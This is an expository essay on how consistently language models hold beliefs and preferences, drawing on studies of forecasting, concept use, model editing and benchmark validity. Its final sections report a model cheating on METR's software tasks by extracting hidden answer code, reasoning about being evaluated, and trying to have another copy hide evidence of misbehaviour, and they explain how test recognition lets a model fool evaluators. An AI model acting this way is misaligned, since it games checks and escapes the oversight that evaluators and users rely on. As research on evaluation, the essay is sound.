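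*Utility Engineering* tested whether wording affected the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and placing the choice inside software logs. The values it calculated for the outcomes correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the models' broad rankings are stable, but two rankings of 500 outcomes can correlate strongly and still disagree about many pairs that are close in value.

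Another result comes closer to testing for consistency everywhere. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the values they had calculated from its choices between pairs. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Agreement was far from perfect, though a mismatch matters little if the model values two paintings almost equally.

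In the other result, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny favouring any country when asked directly. These answers conflict, but they needn't express conflicting beliefs. Training may have taught the model to deny such preferences regardless of what it would choose. Or the instruction to reply only "A" or "B" may have forced it to express a preference it didn't have. An experimenter could test between these explanations by letting it answer "neither" and checking whether the ratio stayed the same.

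### Forecasts of related events

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested something very close to the rain example. In one of their illustrations, a forecaster gives one candidate a 0.5 chance of winning an election and another a 0.7 chance. They measured such conflicts by how much a trader could profit from them.

The trader deals with an automated market whose opening prices are the forecaster's probabilities. If he moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p, he receives ln(p/p₀) if the claim turns out true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it turns out false. Either amount can be negative. The size of the inconsistency is the largest profit he can guarantee himself. For a claim and its negation, with probabilities a and b, that profit is

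−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for a dry day, this comes to about 0.043. The trader gets it by moving rain down to 0.604 and the dry day down to 0.396, which add up to 1:

| Tomorrow | From moving rain | From moving dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.147 | +0.190 | +0.043 |
| Dry | +0.277 | −0.234 | +0.043 |

This is less than the 0.20 that fixed-price tickets would yield, because the market's prices move against the trader as he trades. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation would give roughly that profit. The measure also gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057.

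The advantage of a single unit is that it also works for other rules of probability. Paleka and colleagues used ten rules, including that paraphrases should get the same probability and that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, used GPT-4o to write the related questions, and put each question to the forecaster separately. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, with various prompts. This is how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed four of the checks:

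| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is no more probable than what it implies | 27% | 18% |
| "P and Q" fits the probabilities of P and Q | 24% | 23% |

The first two rows are the most informative. o1-mini failed the negation and paraphrase checks about equally often. If it had a settled credence in each event and only had trouble with the word "not", it should have passed the paraphrase check much more often. This suggests that its probabilities shifted whenever it answered a question afresh, so it probably had no stable credence in many of these events. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, although a second automated check was meant to remove those. The last two rows look better partly because their rules only set limits.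 For example, a forecaster who gives one event 0.2 and something it implies 0.8 can change both numbers a good deal without breaking the rule.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the inconsistencies. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its probabilities with the consistent ones that the trader would have chosen. The repaired forecaster did better on the rules they had used for the repair, but its performance on other rules and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They point out that a forecaster that answered 50% to everything would pass both the negation and paraphrase checks.

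Whether these tests cover more than one task depends on how we divide tasks. If each query is a task, they test more than consistency within a task. But every query has the same purpose and standard of success, so a model could pass all ten checks and still use different credences when giving advice. The trader could profit just as well from an inconsistency involving a credence taken from a plan.

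### Defining a concept and using it

The clearest test across different tasks is by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They note that if a student can define a haiku correctly, we assume she can also recognise one, because people who misunderstand haikus usually get the definition wrong too. A model might instead define a concept perfectly and then apply it in ways that no human misunderstanding would explain. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

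Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they had it sort examples from non-examples, write new examples and edit existing ones. They also had a model write an example or a non-example, then asked the same model in a separate query which it was. For yes-or-no tasks, they doubled the error rates so that guessing scores 1. The table gives the error rates before doubling.

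| Model | Sorted wrongly | Wrote a bad example | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 6.5% |

Failing to write a good example is weak evidence of conflicting beliefs, since many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this with examples of the failures, not tests of people. Their opening case is also consistent with a lack of skill. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. Its explanation and later judgement agree, so the only error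 was in writing the verse.

The sorting errors are better evidence than the writing errors, because sorting takes less skill. Still, someone who says that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables and then accepts a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 may have two incompatible views of haikus, or may have miscounted. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried crediting a model with a concept only if it both defined the concept and sorted some examples correctly. Models that met this condition did only slightly better on further examples, so a few right answers in both tasks still didn't guarantee much about the next answer.

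The last column separates inconsistency from consistent error, which the other columns combine. DeepSeek-R1 sorted almost as many examples wrongly as GPT-4o did, but its judgements of examples it had written almost always matched what it had written them to be. It may have misunderstood some concepts consistently. GPT-4o's answers on the two tasks conflicted about a third of the time, and always answering yes would not have avoided this, since half of the job was to recognise non-examples. Some of these conflicts could still have arisen because GPT-4o wrote a bad example and then judged it correctly, as with the rhymes. An experimenter could find out how many by having people judge the same examples and by repeating the model's judgements to see whether they were stable.

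### Changing one fact

If someone learns that an acquaintance studied architecture and not film, she should also revise her guess about his job. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model revises related answers in this way when researchers alter its weights to change one fact, as others had done with a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

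Nobody knows exactly what evidence an ordinary language model was trained on, so it is hard to say what the model should conclude. Hase and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on text generated from a database of facts. In this text, people's occupations were correlated with where they had studied. The researchers could then calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after reading the same text, and after also receiving strong evidence for a new fact.

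One edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the invented world of the test, the ideal reasoner would now think she was probably a politician rather than a Hollywood producer. The edited model gave the new university but still treated her as a producer. Across the edits that should have changed a related answer in this way, the model always gave the new fact but got the related answer right only 1% of the time. Before the edits, it had got 97% of those related answers right. The edited model also did not accept the statement that the new sentence about Coates "is true".

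Hase and colleagues list three possible explanations for the 1% rate other than conflicting beliefs: the editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the people who wrote its training text instead of holding beliefs of its own. The second is plausible for such a small model. Its probabilities for statements and their negations broke the rules of probability about as badly before the edits as after them, and Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better.

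Editing is also an unusual way to change a belief. Researchers changed the model's weights until it produced a certain sentence, and they may have changed little else. They gave it no evidence about Coates to reason from. If Davidson is right that a belief must affect what else the believer expects, the edited model may never have believed that Coates went to the new university. A fairer test of whether models revise their beliefs consistently would be to tell a model the new fact in conversation, with a reason to accept it, and then ask about her job.

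### Whether more capable models are more consistent

The best evidence that consistency improves with capability comes from Mazeika and colleagues. As models' scores on a general-knowledge test rose, their preferences became less circular, and the values calculated for them predicted their choices better and matched their open-ended answers more often. The closer match with open-ended answers is evidence of better agreement between two tasks, though the tasks are closely related and even the largest models were often inconsistent.

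The more accurate of Paleka and colleagues' forecasters were usually more consistent overall. The correlation between average trader's profit and average forecasting error was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for news questions. It was higher, at 0.92 and 0.71, for the rule that the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 for the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 for the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be more accurate. With so few forecasters, neither figure for the negation rule is a reliable guide to later models.

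Hägele and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Within the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. It is easy to misread this as larger models contradicting themselves more. Since error-incoherence is a share of the error, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent, as in this invented example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance's share |
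|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The larger model's answers vary half as much, but its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is twice as high. Hägele and colleagues found that increasing model size reduced bias faster than variance on the hardest questions. Larger models therefore improved on those questions, but a greater share of their remaining error came from inconsistency.

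Mancoridis and colleagues' results are the most relevant to conflict across tasks, and they show that a model can look more consistent than another on one pair of tasks but less consistent on a different pair. Models trained to reason at length before answering were mostly consistent with their own examples. OpenAI's o3-mini was inconsistent with only 1.5% of them, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. In a second test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, produced both right and slightly wrong answers, and then graded those answers in separate queries. In 33% of cases, o3-mini graded as wrong an answer it had written to be right, or the reverse, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Some of these mismatches may have arisen because a model trying to write a wrong answer accidentally wrote a right one.

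Conflict within one format therefore seems to have fallen as models improved, at least for preferences. These studies don't show whether conflict across tasks has changed, because Mancoridis and colleagues compared models from several companies rather than successive versions of one model, and Hase and colleagues tested a single small model.

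## How the choice of scope changes a reasoning score

An evaluator scoring a model's reasoning has to decide which inconsistencies between its answers count against it. The same answers can score high if she compares them only within each task and much lower if she also compares them across tasks.

### One set of answers, several scores

A language model receives weather data for 50 towns and answers two yes-or-no questions about each: whether it will rain tomorrow, and whether more than 10 millimetres will fall. It answers these 100 questions once in a forecasting task and again, from the same data, in a separate conversation where it is planning outdoor events, giving 200 answers in all.

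Within each task, the evaluator pairs the two answers about each town. They conflict only if the model says it won't rain but that more than 10 millimetres will fall. Across tasks, she pairs the two answers to each question. She also runs both tasks a second time with identical prompts.

| What she compares | Consistent | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers about one town in one task | 95% | 75% |
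| Answers to one question in the two tasks | 78% | 50% |
| Answers to one question in two runs of a task | 85% | 50% |

The within-task score is 95% and the cross-task score is 78%. The within-task check is easier, since a model that answered by tossing coins would pass it 75% of the time. But if we rescale both scores so that coin tossing gives 0 and perfect consistency gives 1, they become 0.80 and 0.56, so the easier check doesn't explain the gap.

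Within a task, 95% of the pairs are consistent, although only 85% of answers stay the same in a second run. This is possible because the two answers about a town come from one conversation, so the first is in the model's context when it gives the second. If the first answer changes in the next run, the second can change with it, and the pair can remain consistent.

The answers disagree 22% of the time across tasks and 15% of the time between two runs of the same task. If changing the task made no difference, we would expect 15% disagreement across tasks too. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for 15 of the 22 points, about two thirds, and the change of task accounts for the other 7.

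This subtraction assumes that the runs vary independently and that the 85% is an average over both tasks. Suppose the model says yes to a question with probability p when forecasting and q when planning. Two forecasts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two plans with probability 2q(1 − q), and a forecast and a plan with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repeat figures from the cross-task figure gives

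p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

The remaining 7 points are therefore the average squared difference between the two probabilities. They could come from seven questions on which the model always gives opposite answers in the two tasks, or from 28 questions on which it always says yes in one task and says yes half the time in the other, since 28 × 0.5² = 7. The evaluator would need more runs of each question to find out which.

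It is also possible that the change of task had no effect. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points if we treat all the comparisons as independent. She would need roughly 200 questions in each task to distinguish a difference of this size from sampling error.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real comparison of this kind, though between two versions of a prompt and not between two tasks. It measured how often six models gave the same answer to a problem about "front" and "behind" when the prompt changed to an equivalent one, and how often they did so when the prompt stayed the same. Here are four of them:

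| Model | Identical prompts agree | Equivalent prompts agree | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 85.7% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.1% | 67.1% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 57.3% | 7.5 |

The last column suggests that GPT-5-mini is about as sensitive to wording as GPT-5 but varies more from run to run, although it seems far more sensitive when only the figures for equivalent prompts are compared. This conclusion is tentative because the experiment repeated only the original prompts, and the equivalent ones might vary more or less.

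Many evaluations can't correct for variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each version of each question once, so it treats its estimate of sensitivity to prompts as an upper limit that may include this variation. Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes it choose the most likely next word each time, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates to the model can still change its answers.

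### Proving errors without an answer key

The evaluator can also calculate an upper limit on the model's accuracy before anyone knows tomorrow's weather. Each question has the same right answer in both tasks, so when the model says yes in one and no in the other, exactly one answer is wrong. With 22 conflicting pairs, at least 22 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the model's accuracy is at most 89%.

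Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this reasoning where no human could mark the answers. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They had set the program to evaluate the same board the same way every time, so random variation can't explain the changes. At least one evaluation in each of these cases was wrong.

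A conflict between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong, and two answers that agree may both be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) makes this point in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* about language models that grade other models. If two graders disagree, they can't both be perfect, but if they agree, they may have made the same mistake. In the weather example, if both answers are wrong in k of the 78 agreeing pairs, the total number of wrong answers is 22 + 2k, which could be as high as 178.

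The evaluator also can't add the five conflicts within tasks to the 22 across tasks and claim 27 errors. Suppose the model forecasts that it won't rain in some town but that more than 10 millimetres will fall, and then answers yes to both questions when planning. Its one mistaken "no" could cause both a conflict within the forecast and another between the tasks.

### Requiring every check to succeed

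The evaluator might instead adopt the strictest global standard and call the model rational only if it passes every check. If it passes each of 20 independent checks with a probability of 0.95, the probability that it passes them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

With 100 checks, the probability of passing all of them falls to 0.6%. Even a model that passed 99% of checks would fail at least one of 100 about 63% of the time. Almost any agent fails this standard if the evaluator runs enough checks, so the verdict depends largely on the number of checks. However, the checks may not be independent. If the model's failures were all in a few subjects, it would pass the whole set more often.

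To apply Davidson's requirement that attitudes largely fit together, we need to measure degrees of coherence. One possible measure is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make the whole set consistent, which here is at least 22 out of 200. Thorn (1998), in *The Normative Character of Interpretation and Mental Explanation*, also proposed using formal measures of coherence when interpreting an agent. We can use such a measure to compare models, but not to determine how much incoherence is compatible with having beliefs.

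### What each score supports

The bounded score of 95% supports the claim that the model's answers will mostly fit together within similar forecasting or planning tasks. The cross-task score of 78% supports warning users that the model's forecast for a town is a poor guide to what it will assume when it plans an event there. The repeat score of 85% shows how much of that unreliability users would face even without changing the task. None of these scores alone justifies saying the model "reasons well".

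In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for it in 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to test language models. About 18.5% of the benchmarks were about reasoning. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing the 445 benchmarks gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they ask for more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence about logical reasoning.

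Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes what would justify a broader claim. He argues that no single task defines reasoning, which includes continuing sequences, drawing conclusions from premises and planning. Psychologists also expect reasoning to correlate with some other abilities, such as working memory, but not with emotional intelligence. A researcher should therefore test many tasks and check whether models' scores are related in the expected ways. Freiesleben compares this to W. V. Quine's view that a term gets its meaning from its place in a web of other terms. This resembles Davidson's holism, but concerns the meaning of the word "reasoning" rather than a model's beliefs.

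Related scores can be misleading, though. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the "ability" that standard statistical methods infer from many scores may be little more than model size. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that tests of common sense predicted 23 models' performance better on some other tasks than on others, and that a test's label was rarely a good guide to which tasks it predicted. To support a claim about common sense, a score should add information beyond the model's general capability.

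Even closely related scores on two tasks don't show that a model has stable beliefs. Suppose two models each get 89 of the 100 weather questions right in both tasks. One gets the same 11 wrong each time, so its answers never conflict. The other gets a different 11 wrong in each task, so 22 of its answers conflict. A claim about general reasoning requires good performance on varied tasks. To support a claim about stable beliefs, a model's answers about the same proposition must agree across tasks, apart from ordinary variation.

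*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers an unusually wide range of tasks in six domains, including psychology, economics and game theory. In the psychology domain, the model fills in a questionnaire about how much it enjoys thinking. In the cognitive science domain, it takes a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. A model could describe itself as a careful thinker and then give all the tempting answers. It would score high on the questionnaire and low on the test, but neither score would reflect the conflict between its answers.

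But different behaviour in two domains isn't always a conflict. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Zhou and colleagues therefore count betrayal as rational in that game, but they reward cooperation when the game repeats indefinitely. A model that betrays in the single game and cooperates in the repeated one can have the same beliefs and aims in both.

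### Scores that depended on the evaluator's choices

A task's materials and standard of success help define it, and two results from 2026 show how much they can matter. The first, which concerns materials, came in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's leading model on a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

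Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different settings for how much the model reasons. At its maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

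Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort the result. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including The Next Web in its own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

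The other result is about the standard of success. In June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

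| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI to judge Sol's abilities.

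Astra had different information under the two harnesses, and METR applied different scoring rules to the same attempts, so neither case shows that a model had inconsistent beliefs.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it realises that someone is testing it. METR observed Sol reasoning about the environment of the evaluation, though it gives no figure for how often this happened. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

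Invented figures show why this matters for safety. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real, but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the rate that evaluators measure is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

In real use, the invented model's rate is 10% if it never mistakes its work for a test. Thousands more tests of the same kind would only make the evaluators more confident in the 2.8% figure. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) notes that a benchmark with unstable results can't predict behaviour even within its own narrow setting. Stable results aren't enough either, because the model's behaviour during tests could be perfectly stable and still be misleading.

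It would be better for the evaluators to compare tests the model recognised with tests it didn't. If its written reasoning reliably showed which tests it recognised, they would find the rates of 1% and 10%. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the tests it fails to recognise may differ from the others in ways that also affect its behaviour. Evidence from real use is therefore especially valuable. METR was reassured that OpenAI had extensively monitored Sol's use inside the company and shared the incidents it found, including attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer such problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

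A model that behaves better during tests can still have consistent beliefs. It may always believe that evaluators punish rule-breaking and that nobody is watching the rest of the time, and pursue the same aim in both situations. Such a model could pass every check of whether its beliefs are consistent, and that consistency would help it deceive its evaluators. Evaluators concerned with safety therefore need to compare a model's behavior, as well as its beliefs, across contexts.
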